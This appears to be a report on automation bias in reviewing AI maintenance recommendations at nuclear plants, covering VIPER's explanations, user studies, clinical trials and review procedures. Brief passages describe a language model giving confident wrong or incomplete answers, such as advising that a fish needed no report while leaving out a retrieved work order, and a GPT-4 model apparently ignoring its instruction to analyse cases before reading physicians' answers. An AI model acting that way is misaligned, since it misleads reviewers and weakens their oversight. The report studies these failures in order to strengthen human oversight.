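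Stein's best example of organisational failure is from the 2003 Iraq war, when operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A later analysis that he cites attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system's identification of targets and to training that put too little emphasis on checking it. The operators had very little time to decide, so the case is better evidence about training than about reviews where people have more time.

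Stein's argument applies only partly to maintenance, which falls somewhere between a cockpit and a licensing review. Sorting condition reports resembles the work he describes, because staff handle thousands of documents and may look only at the exceptions. His concern about lost skill is plausible in an industry that expects many retirements and hopes not to replace everyone who leaves. In pump diagnosis, mechanics sometimes open the machine and find out whether the diagnosis was right, a check that document review often lacks. This can keep engineers from growing careless about repairs, but it helps less with decisions to defer work.

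### Measuring reliance

It is hard to tell whether reviewers are becoming careless from how often they accept the model's advice. A reviewer who accepts 95% of recommendations may be correctly rejecting the bad ones or may hardly be reading them. Signal detection theory separates these cases. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* uses it to describe cockpit alerts by how well a system distinguishes real events from harmless ones and where its designers set the threshold. The theory can also describe a reviewer by how well they distinguish good recommendations from bad ones and how readily they accept recommendations in general.

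A reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well that person tells right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z reverses the Φ used earlier for remaining useful life. For example, z(0.95) is 1.645, because 95% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.645. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a sensitivity of zero. The reviewer's leaning, written c, measures the general tendency to accept or reject:

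c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A negative c means the reviewer leans towards accepting advice. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right and 100 wrong.

| Reviewer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning (c) | Correct decisions | Wrong advice caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
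| Engineer, first months | 95% | 60% | 1.4 | −0.9 | 895 | 40 |
| Same engineer, two years later | 99% | 90% | 1.0 | −1.8 | 901 | 10 |
| Sceptical colleague | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | +0.9 | 455 | 95 |

After two years the engineer catches 10 wrong recommendations instead of 40. The total number of correct decisions has risen slightly, so a manager who looked only at that total would see an improvement. The engineer has become more willing to accept advice and also worse at telling good advice from bad. Sensitivity, which measures that ability, has fallen from about 1.4 to 1.0, as one would expect if the engineer had stopped checking.

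The sceptical colleague can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones as well as the engineer could at the start, yet rejects 540 correct ones. Training in reading vibration trends probably wouldn't help this person much, but evidence about the model's track record might.

The best leaning depends on what each mistake costs:

best c = ln[(share of advice that is wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (share that is right × cost of rejecting right advice)] / d′

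In the earlier pump example, leaving a faulty pump running until the outage had an expected failure cost of $600,000, and repairing it cost $150,000. If inspection isn't an option, accepting a wrong recommendation to wait therefore costs about $450,000 more than repairing the pump, while rejecting a right one wastes $150,000. With a sensitivity of 1.4 and advice that is right 90% of the time, the best leaning is about −0.8. For recommendations to repair, the two costs are swapped and the best leaning is about −2.4, which means accepting nearly all of them. A reviewer who treats both kinds of recommendation alike is probably too quick to agree to waiting or too slow to agree to repairs, so a plant should measure a reviewer's leaning separately for each kind.

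*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using signal detection theory to compare how much users trust language models in nuclear power with how much the models deserve that trust. It describes the evaluation of both as an open area for research.

Good models give little wrong advice, so a plant has few cases for measuring how often an engineer accepts it. Suppose a plant can confirm only ten wrong recommendations in a year, and the engineer accepted six of them. The measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If the engineer accepts 95% of right advice, the sensitivity could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 2.3. The plant couldn't tell from a year of ordinary work whether the engineer had changed.

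## What explanations and displays change

Reviewers who follow wrong advice have often failed to look at the other evidence. Developers therefore try to show more of that evidence on screen, along with the model's reasons for its diagnosis. VIPER, the Idaho software that diagnoses pumps at Salem, shows both.

### How LIME explains a diagnosis

VIPER generates its explanations with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which estimates how much each reading contributed to a single diagnosis. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with either a random forest or a neural network.

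In a hypothetical example, a model diagnoses a pump's diffuser fault with 90% confidence. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the pump's readings and runs the model on them. If the model's confidence averages 30% when the bearing temperature is changed, that temperature had added about 60 percentage points to its confidence. If confidence rises to 95% when a different reading is changed, that reading had lowered it by about 5 points.

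Most copies differ from the original in several readings at once, so LIME separates their effects by fitting a simple formula:

model's confidence ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a reading is still in its original range and 0 if it isn't. LIME chooses b and the weights w that make this total as small as possible:

sum over all copies of [closeness to the real readings × (model's confidence − formula's estimate)²]

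The screen shows the weights as bars, some for the diagnosis and some against it. The weights describe the model's behaviour only near the present readings. LIME also usually varies each reading separately, so some of the copies combine readings that couldn't occur together, such as a very high motor current and cool windings. The model's outputs for those copies still affect the bars.

In the Salem case with a real diffuser fault, the random forest and the neural network both diagnosed the fault correctly, but LIME ranked a different reading first for each. For the random forest, the top reading was the temperature of one motor bearing, which was between 90.56 °F and 107.91 °F. In Salem's records, that bearing's temperature is usually in this range during diffuser faults, and mostly lower or higher when pumps are healthy or fouled.

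The neural network's most important reading was the rise in water temperature across the condenser, which counted against its correct diagnosis of a diffuser fault. A large rise suggests waterbox fouling, but the other readings together outweighed it. An engineer who saw only a ranked list, without the direction of each bar, could easily have taken the temperature reading as support for the diagnosis. Walker and colleagues also warn that the length of the bars can't be compared between models.

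### Why the explanation isn't evidence about the pump

LIME uses only the model and the readings the model received, so its bars would look the same whether the bearing was really at 100 °F or a broken thermometer showed 100 °F. For an engineer who already has the readings and the diagnosis, the bars add no evidence of a fault. They can only help the engineer choose which reading to check.

Agreement between the models' explanations doesn't show that their diagnoses are correct either. In the fourth Salem case, all three models relied most on the same reading, and two of them missed the fouling. The two models that correctly diagnosed the diffuser fault relied on different readings.

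An explanation can still help an engineer spot a bad reason. The random forest learned about diffuser faults from roughly three weeks of pump time, and Salem's bearings run hotter in summer. If those faults all happened in one season, the forest may have partly learned to recognise the season. The bars would show "bearing temperature" either way, but an engineer who knew the dates of the faults might become suspicious.

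### What Idaho's user studies measured

Walker and colleagues tested VIPER's screens with people in the industry twice. The first time, they set up a booth at a utility's innovation week, in a training centre outside the plant's security fence. They demonstrated the software on a laptop for two to five minutes and then asked up to four questions. Between 14 and 24 employees answered each question, and at least three of the visitors were control room operators.

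In 17 of 22 comments about unnecessary information, participants said there was none. When the researchers asked what was missing, the most common answer was "nothing", given in five of 23 comments. Three of the others were requests for minimum and maximum values to compare with current readings, and two were requests for the time to failure. When asked what the team should study next, seven people chose whether more information would increase trust in the diagnosis, and five chose whether the diagnosis helps with decisions.

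Walker and colleagues concluded that, broadly, more information on the screen was better. But the participants had watched a short demonstration without using the software. They also gave their answers face to face to the team presenting it, which probably made them reluctant to call any of the information useless.

The second study was more thorough but had only seven participants, with a combined 50 years of nuclear maintenance experience. They took part remotely, and a researcher operated the software on their instructions. For ten minutes, before anyone had explained the screen, they described aloud how they interpreted it. A researcher then took them through a diagnosis of waterbox fouling, and they answered interview questions and filled in questionnaires.

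| What participants rated | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, in the interview | 1 (confusing) to 7 (clear) | 5.2 |
| Mental demand | 1 (low) to 20 (high) | 7.0 |
| Effort | 1 to 20 | 5.3 |
| Frustration | 1 to 20 | 6.3 |
| Attention needed | 1 to 20 | 12.7 |
| Information available | 1 to 20 | 16.0 |

The ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration come from NASA's Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and the last two come from a situation awareness questionnaire originally written for pilots. All of these ratings are self-reported, so someone who has overlooked a fault can still report feeling well informed.

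Six of the seven participants correctly named the diagnosis on the screen, so the screen was readable. The study didn't measure whether they would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. Most said they used the feature importance table to verify the model's answer. Walker and colleagues took this as a sign that the table was working as intended, but it is also concerning because the table only shows what the model relied on and can't verify anything about the pump.

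The researchers also recommended making the combined diagnosis stand out more from the individual models' diagnoses. In the fourth Salem case, the combined diagnosis was wrong, and bolder type would have drawn more attention to it.

The American Nuclear Society (2025) lists two follow-up papers from Idaho in its programme for a June 2025 conference, one on the maintenance screen and one on the chatbot. The chatbot paper used heuristic evaluation, in which specialists compare a design with a list of principles, so it wouldn't measure how many errors engineers catch. Walker and colleagues have proposed a more useful experiment that would compare people's decisions with and without the model's diagnosis. Making some of the diagnoses deliberately wrong would show whether the screen helps engineers reject them.

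### What happened when doctors saw wrong advice explained

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of test in medicine for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and each clinician saw nine cases. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from models the researchers had made systematically biased.

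| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations may have reduced the harm from biased advice by about two points, but Stein notes that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians who saw a biased model's explanation still did much worse than they had without AI.

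The table also gives a rough idea of how good a model must be to be worth using. Without explanations, the gains and losses cancel out when about 80% of the advice comes from the standard model, because 0.80 × 2.9 is about the same as 0.20 × 11.3. With explanations, the figure is about 67%, but the difference could be due to chance. The figures come from written cases, in which clinicians couldn't order another test, whereas a system engineer usually can.

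Later evidence on explanations is mixed, partly because many studies don't test wrong advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation as well, but the last gain wasn't significant. In another experiment in the review, 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation, assigned at random. The group whose explanations showed how an image would have to change to get a different diagnosis reported better understanding and more trust than the group that saw explanations from LIME. Higher trust would be a drawback if the diagnosis were wrong.

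Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance for physicians in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Stein reports that in a trial on chest pain, help from the language model GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. These gains are large, but the results don't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of good advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit in its title, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct.

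### Explanations that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason why so many experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In most of the tasks they used, checking the explanation was hard, about as hard as doing the task unaided. People save little effort by checking in such cases, so they either do the task themselves or accept the AI's answer. The paper presents evidence that explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy. For example, finding the way through a maze may take minutes, but anyone can check a path someone has drawn in a few seconds.

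This could explain the clinical result, since judging whether an AI has highlighted the right part of a chest image takes much of the skill needed to read the image. LIME's bars are similarly hard to check, because an engineer who wants to know whether 100 °F points to a diffuser fault has to find the pump's history, past repairs and load.

A reviewer who weighs the effort will check advice only if:

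cost of checking < P(advice is wrong) × P(check reveals it) × cost of accepting wrong advice

Suppose, with invented figures, that accepting wrong advice would give the engineer three hours of extra work, and that a check always reveals the error. If 10% of the advice is wrong, a check saves the engineer 18 minutes on average, so a five-minute check is worth making but a 50-minute one isn't. If only 2% is wrong, the saving falls to under four minutes, and even the five-minute check no longer looks worthwhile.

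The plant has much more to lose than its engineers do. In the earlier pump example, accepting wrong advice to wait cost about $450,000 more than repairing the pump. At a 2% error rate, the average loss is $9,000 per recommendation, which easily justifies an hour of checking. A better screen makes engineers more willing to check, but still less willing than the plant needs them to be, so the plant may have to require checks they would rather skip.

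For the warm bearing, a maintenance screen could make four kinds of evidence quick to check.

| On the screen | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature trend, with load and river temperature on the same time axis | A sudden jump, which suggests a sensor fault or an operating change more than wear | A thermometer that drifts slowly |
| Normal range for this pump at this load and season | Whether 68 °C is unusual today | A fault already present when engineers recorded the "normal" data |
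| Operating log beside the trend | That someone switched off the neighbouring pump that morning | An action nobody logged |
| Similar past cases, with what mechanics found | That earlier alerts like this one turned out to be a blocked cooler | A fault the plant has never had |

Displays of past cases need the most care because, if the software selects cases using the readings the model relied on, it will tend to return ones that support the diagnosis. The screen should also show the closest case in which mechanics found something else.

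All four depend partly on the plant's existing sensors and records, so none can replace a reading taken with a portable thermometer. They also appear only when an engineer opens the pump's page. A pump with no alert usually gets no explanation, so better explanations do little to prevent errors of omission.

### Showing confidence and normal ranges

VIPER's forecast graph shows uncertainty as a shaded cone around the predicted line. When Walker and colleagues asked the seven participants what was redundant or unnecessary, four mentioned the cone, and the researchers suggested a lighter shade of grey. Without the cone, the engineer sees a single line that looks precise. Some employees asked for a time to failure, which would create the same problem if the screen showed only "60 days". The chance of failure before the next outage would be more useful.

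A percentage is also easier to judge next to the model's record. With the earlier invented figures, the screen could show "bearing wear, 90%" and add that mechanics found the fault in 35 of the 50 pumps they opened after similar predictions.

Normal ranges are useful only if they fit the current conditions. A bearing that reaches 70 °C in August might be within its yearly range at 68 °C in January, but hotter than any January reading at the same load. A display with a single green band for all seasons would show that temperature as normal.

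*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a control room screen that combines many of these elements. Operators can see possible diagnoses with confidence levels, the systems that contributed to each, current readings with setpoints and trends, and the time left before the reactor would trip. A true-or-false table shows whether the plant meets the conditions for entering the relevant abnormal operating procedure, which is meant to prevent an emergency.

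Cho and Lee want operators to compare several diagnoses, but their screen first shows only the leading one. Operators must select it to see the alternatives. Those in a hurry may never do so, and those who do may already be anchored by the first diagnosis. The screen also shows sensor checks only when the software has found a fault, so an empty space could mean that the sensors are fine or that the check missed something. Cho and Lee haven't yet tested the design with operators, but they plan to measure diagnostic accuracy and response time on a simulator.

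Idaho researchers are studying how to display confidence in a chatbot's answers. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe experiments then under way on how colour coding affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. They also warn that too much supporting information can obscure the important message.

### Explanations written by a language model

VIPER has a help page where engineers can ask a language model about a diagnosis. The software searches technical reports or work orders for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The quality of the answer depends heavily on those passages. Walker and colleagues showed this by asking the model what a CWS is. At Salem, the abbreviation stands for the circulating water system.

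Without any passages to draw on, the model took "CWS" to mean "condensate water system" and described the wrong equipment. The researchers then gave it a British text about criticality warning systems, which have the same initials but detect accidental nuclear chain reactions. The model confidently listed detectors, alarms and evacuation plans. It described the pumps and condenser only when given the right report. All three answers were fluent, so an engineer new to the plant would have had little reason to prefer the last one.

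To catch unsupported text, VIPER's developers use a factual score. Software breaks an answer into short claims and checks each one against a reference document:

factual score = number of supported claims / total number of claims

When the chosen scoring tool marked a claim as supported, human evaluators agreed 77% of the time. In a test on descriptions of plant diagrams, an answer passed if it scored above 0.4, so it could pass with more than half of its claims unsupported. In another test, on differences between the cooling systems at Salem and Hope Creek, nine of 15 answers passed, but human evaluators judged four of those nine to be wrong.

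The score gives every claim the same weight, so an answer with nine correct background facts and one wrong instruction would score 0.9. The score also doesn't penalise omissions, and a claim can match its reference document and still be false.

One of the developers' examples illustrates the last problem. The question was whether to report a fish found in the racks that keep debris out of the pumps. The model's answer assumed the fish was an Atlantic sturgeon and stated that no report was needed because the species wasn't endangered. Work orders from 2010 supported this, but the US government listed the region's Atlantic sturgeon as endangered in 2012. The answer did include a warning that the model's information ended in 2011 and that the user should check current rules. However, it didn't mention a 2011 work order that the software had also retrieved, whose title referred to a four-hour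 report to the NRC, apparently about a dead endangered animal.

VIPER colours supported sentences green and neutral ones yellow, but leaves sentences that contradict the reference document uncoloured. The sentences an engineer most needs to question therefore look like ordinary text, and colouring them red would be better.

The help page can also use an image-reading model to describe VIPER's own graphs. In the developers' tests, the model expanded DT, short for the differential temperature across the condenser, as "decision tree" in one answer and "digital thermometer" in another. It also described a panel that didn't exist. When asked about the graph that compares the current reading with past ones, it left out the line marking the current reading, even after a follow-up question. It named two different readings as the most important sign of an unhealthy pump when describing a LIME chart.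 Walker and colleagues discuss several of these errors, but they write in their summary that the model interpreted every area and plot correctly.

These were small open models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. A better model could still receive an outdated work order, and more polished writing would make its remaining errors harder to notice. Checking a page of prose without links may also take longer than reading the graphs, whereas an engineer can verify "the bearing has warmed by 8 °C in three weeks" in seconds if the sentence links to the trend.

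## Review procedures that keep human judgement independent

A human check helps most when the reviewer and the model make mistakes on different cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misses 10% of pump faults and an engineer who examines the same pumps misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of faults will get past both (0.10 × 0.20). If the engineer repeats four in five of the model's misses, 8% will get past both (0.10 × 0.80).

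Testing the model and the engineer separately would not show the plant that they miss many of the same faults. Someone has to compare which faults each of them missed. An engineer who misses 80 of the 100 faults the model missed and 120 of the 900 it caught has an overall miss rate of 20%, the same as an engineer who misses 20% of each group.

An engineer and a model can miss the same fault because the engineer sees the model's answer and stops looking, because both rely on the same broken thermometer, or because the fault is hard for anyone to recognise. Hiding the model's answer from the engineer solves only the first of these problems.

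### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

The software can hide its recommendation until an engineer has studied the pump's trends and logs and written down a conclusion. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they accept advice automatically. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar protocol in which accountants must record a conclusion, their main evidence and their confidence from 0 to 100% before they see the language model's answer. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first view.

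*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports one of the main experiments. Its 199 online participants chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others made participants decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to request the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, these obstacles cut the share of answers that followed it from 64% to 48%. But only 27% of the answers given with the obstacles were correct in those cases, compared with 49% among people who had no AI. Across all the meals, the obstacles did not significantly change performance.

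People who judge a case before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a correct judgement once they see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI. When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the advice. The people who judged first then saw the wrong advice and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% were right after this step, which wasn't significantly better than the 34% in the other group. When the AI was right, the people who judged first did worse, with 35% judging both of those cases correctly, compared with 63% of those who saw the advice first.

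Experts tend to have the opposite problem and stick to what they wrote. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds only 5% of the time and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording their findings first took no measurable extra time, though with so few radiologists the study could have missed a modest difference.

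*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall and those who saw it second scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Physicians without AI scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI, a customised GPT-4, scored at least as well alone as the physicians did with it, so the trial is a weak test of how people handle wrong advice.

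In the same trial, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it hadn't. At a plant, the software should store its recommendation before it receives the engineer's view, because its agreement means little if that view may have influenced it.

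Methods that force people to think don't always reduce bias from AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed to do so.

Asking engineers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation is therefore a good way to get an opinion the AI hasn't influenced, but it does little to help them weigh the recommendation well. If an engineer's judgement about a pump differs from the software's output, a new measurement is a better way to settle the question than asking the same engineer to think again. Judging first probably matters most just before an outage, since Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists' estimates moved further toward the advice they were given when they were under time pressure.

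### Checking evidence the model did not use

Engineers can reduce the errors they share with the model by checking at least one piece of evidence it did not have. If a model monitoring a pump uses temperature and motor current, the check might be a vibration reading, an oil sample or a visit to the pump, rather than another look at the temperature trend.

Suppose the software recommends deferral and, with invented figures, there is a 5% chance that it has overlooked a serious fault. A vibration check catches 80% of such faults and wrongly reports one in 5% of sound pumps. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is:

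(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%

The calculation assumes that the check's errors are unrelated to the model's. An engineer should also choose the check before opening the recommendation. Otherwise, the model's diagnosis may determine where the engineer looks. Someone who has just read "bearing wear" will probably ask about the bearing and may not think of the oil pump.

The case for this practice rests on probability and on Skitka's finding that people often fail to look at other evidence. No one seems to have tested it in plant maintenance. It takes a technician's time and sometimes exposes them to radiation, so it suits a pump in an accessible building better than a valve near the reactor.

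Stein recommends linking every AI finding to the documents and facts behind it. Those links make a misquoted work order easier to find, but they lead only to evidence the model used.

### A second reviewer who starts from the evidence

In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but each pair shared a screen and saw the same advice. A blind second reviewer, by contrast, receives the trends, logs and measurements without the software's conclusion or the first engineer's.

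*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Accuracy rose most when the tie-breaker was highly skilled, so a plant should save its most experienced engineers for this role.

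The method does worse when the AI is wrong. In those disagreements, tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the advice directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The tie-breakers hadn't seen the AI's answer, so it couldn't have influenced them, but the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

This matters for deferrals. Compared with ordinary advice, the method was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The gain therefore disappears if mistakes made when the AI is wrong cost about three times as much as mistakes made when it is right:

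(0.77 × 10.4) / (0.23 × 11.9) ≈ 2.9

In the earlier pump example, wrongly accepting advice to wait cost three times as much as wrongly rejecting it, so a plant shouldn't let a tie-breaking vote approve a deferral. A safer rule is to get more evidence whenever the first engineer disagrees with a recommendation to wait, and to use the blind second reviewer when the engineer agrees, in case the engineer has made the same mistake as the AI. Nobody appears to have tested this rule, and it could become expensive. If a third of recommendations led to a $20,000 inspection, the average cost would be about $6,700 per recommendation, so engineers should start with the cheapest measurement that could settle the question.

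### Planted cases

A plant can test whether reviewers notice bad advice by deliberately giving them some. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A maintenance team could replay an old pump failure with a wrong diagnosis, or alter a recommendation, and see whether the engineer objects.

Planted cases also provide enough bad advice to measure how an engineer responds to it, which a year of ordinary work rarely does. If an engineer accepted 30 of 50 planted recommendations, the true acceptance rate would probably be between about 45% and 74%, a much narrower range than ten real cases would give.

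Planted cases may also make checking more worthwhile. With the earlier figures, a five-minute check wasn't worth the engineer's effort when only 2% of the advice was wrong. If planted cases raised the rate to 4%, and missing one caused as much extra work as missing a real error, the check would save about seven minutes on average.

Stein recommends blind tests of this kind for nuclear safety reviews and suggests watching for a fall in the number of errors caught, but he doesn't report a trial of them. He notes that in aviation, training with deliberate automation failures works better than warnings alone, although it doesn't eliminate the bias. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the Halden research project in Norway raises what he calls a "wild idea" of giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active.

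Testing reviewers with planted bad advice would be dangerous on a running plant unless someone could stop the advice before it had any effect. The software should cancel each planted recommendation before it creates a work order, and a named person outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases. These cases don't belong in a live operability determination, where a few hours of confusion could matter. Engineers should know that the programme exists, because those who discover it by accident may start treating genuine alerts as tests.

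### Working without the tool

Bye shares Stein's worry about lost skills and asks whether a generation that has always monitored and reviewed will still be able to step in. Stein proposes doing selected work without AI on a fixed schedule, which requires the plant to keep the underlying data, the older analysis tools and the manual procedures.

For example, an engineer could spend two days each quarter assessing 20 pumps from raw trends without seeing the software's output, while a colleague watches its urgent alerts. When mechanics later open some of those pumps, staff can see which faults the engineer missed, which the model missed and how many both missed. The overlap in missed faults accounted for the difference between 2% and 8% in the opening example. Confirmed faults are rare, so a utility would have to pool data from several years or plants to estimate the overlap.

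The two days cost about 3% of the engineer's working time. Whether that is enough to preserve the skill is unknown.

### Freedom to reject advice

Stein warns that formal rules for independent review will fail if people who challenge the AI are penalised for it through schedule pressure or friction with managers. He recommends requiring reviewers to record their doubts and the alternatives they considered, so that disagreement becomes a normal part of the job.

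Agudo and colleagues describe how officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and depart from its ratings only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, but the software doesn't show officials this figure. They may not have known how often the high ratings were wrong, so the low rate of disagreement doesn't establish that they feared a penalty.

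Accepting a recommendation on a maintenance screen should take as much effort as rejecting it, so if rejection requires a written reason, acceptance should too. Managers shouldn't set targets for acceptance rates. An engineer who doubts a deferral should be able to order a vibration reading without first persuading the manager whose schedule it would disrupt.

Some engineers, like the sceptical colleague in the earlier table, will use this freedom to reject a lot of good advice. It is better to show them how their rejections turned out than to take away their authority to reject.

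### Hiding doubtful answers

Another approach is for software to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each of them treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all the AI's predictions or to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the harmful ones. These are the results for conditions the researchers had identified as having potentially harmful predictions:

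| | Clinicians alone | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all the unneeded treatment that the wrong advice had caused. But clinicians still missed far more needed treatments than they did without the AI, and the pattern was the same for diagnoses. When the model showed no prediction for a condition, they may have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though they had to tick a box confirming that a missing prediction didn't mean this. They may also have thought more readily of the conditions the AI did list. In an exploratory comparison, misses rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had.

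Real maintenance software would probably do worse than the system in this study, because it has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one. They also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of those hidden, to imitate an imperfect system.

For a pump, the equivalent of a missed treatment is a fault that nobody repairs. If the software can't diagnose unusual readings and shows a blank space or "no diagnosis", staff could think the pump is fine. It would be safer to show "Unusual readings, cause unknown, inspection needed", and the alert should stay open until an engineer has recorded a cause.

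### Matching the review to the consequences

No plant could apply every practice to every recommendation. Under graded review, the plant decides how much checking to do based on how much harm a wrong decision could cause and how easily it could be reversed. Stein would have reviewers reach their own judgement before seeing the AI output only for findings that matter to safety.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a range of policies, from accepting every recommendation to solving the problem first and consulting AI only when unsure. Under several of them, users routinely accept advice when the AI is confident. That is risky in maintenance, where confidence figures are often poorly calibrated and a confident mistake can have serious consequences. Low confidence is a good reason to add checks, but the checks warranted by the consequences of an error should stay in place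 however confident the AI is.

A plant might grade recommendations like this:

| Recommendation | Harm if wrong | Can the plant reverse it? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an extra vibration reading | A wasted trip | Nothing to reverse | Accept, and audit a sample |
| Dismantle a circulating water pump | Lost output, possible repair errors | Partly | Own judgement first and one outside measurement |
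| Defer work on that pump | A failure costing $2 million | Yes, until it fails | The same, with monitoring until the work is done |
| Defer inspection of a weld in the reactor coolant system | A leak of reactor coolant | Only by shutting down | All of these, and a blind second reviewer |

A person or a fixed rule based on the equipment should set the grade of review. If the software's own priority rating sets it, a serious fault that the software marks as minor will get the least review. Dismissing an alert also needs a grade, because it may have the same effect as deferring maintenance.

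### From silent trial to automatic action

New software should start with a silent trial, in which it makes predictions that nobody uses for decisions. Engineers then compare the predictions with their own findings. If the results are good, the software can begin giving advice that a person must approve. Later it might carry out a few harmless actions without approval, such as opening a condition report or requesting an extra reading.

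Bye points out that maintenance engineers have more time to consider advice than control room operators do, which should make oversight easier. He also warns that maintenance can leave hidden faults that affect safety later. If a tool becomes able to change the plant's state directly, he would apply the same requirements to it as to control room systems.

| Stage | Conditions for moving forward | Reasons to move back |
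|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missed faults and false alerts stay within limits set in advance, across all seasons and operating states | New sensors or major equipment changes restart the trial |
| Advice | A good record for the specific action, and reviewers still catch planted errors | A serious missed fault, a model update or a fall in planted errors caught |
| Limited automatic action | Each further action goes through its own trial | An action outside the agreed limits, or one that staff couldn't stop |

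Ahmed Wafi's staged approach, reported by Power Magazine, relies on growing confidence. Confidence is a poor criterion by itself because a team may just have got used to the tool. A plant can do better by requiring that engineers still catch a set share of planted errors, for example 80%.

A shift manager should be able to immediately switch the software off or return it to giving only advice, while giving it more authority should require a written decision by a named manager. The plant also needs enough people who can do the work without the software, or managers will hesitate to switch it off.

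### One deferral, step by step

Suppose the software recommends leaving the warm bearing alone until the outage in 45 days. Another circulating water pump is already under repair, so losing the pump with the warm bearing could force the turbine offline. The figures and times below are invented.

1. A planner gives the decision a high grade because of the other pump. The system engineer receives a notice that a decision is due, without the recommendation.
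2. The engineer spends 15 minutes on the trends, shift log and repair history, then writes: "Early bearing wear. 6% chance of failure before the outage. Defer if vibration is normal." The software saves this with the time and locks it.
3. A technician measures vibration and checks the temperature with a portable thermometer, which takes 45 minutes. If either result contradicts the plant's readings, the engineer investigates that before going further.
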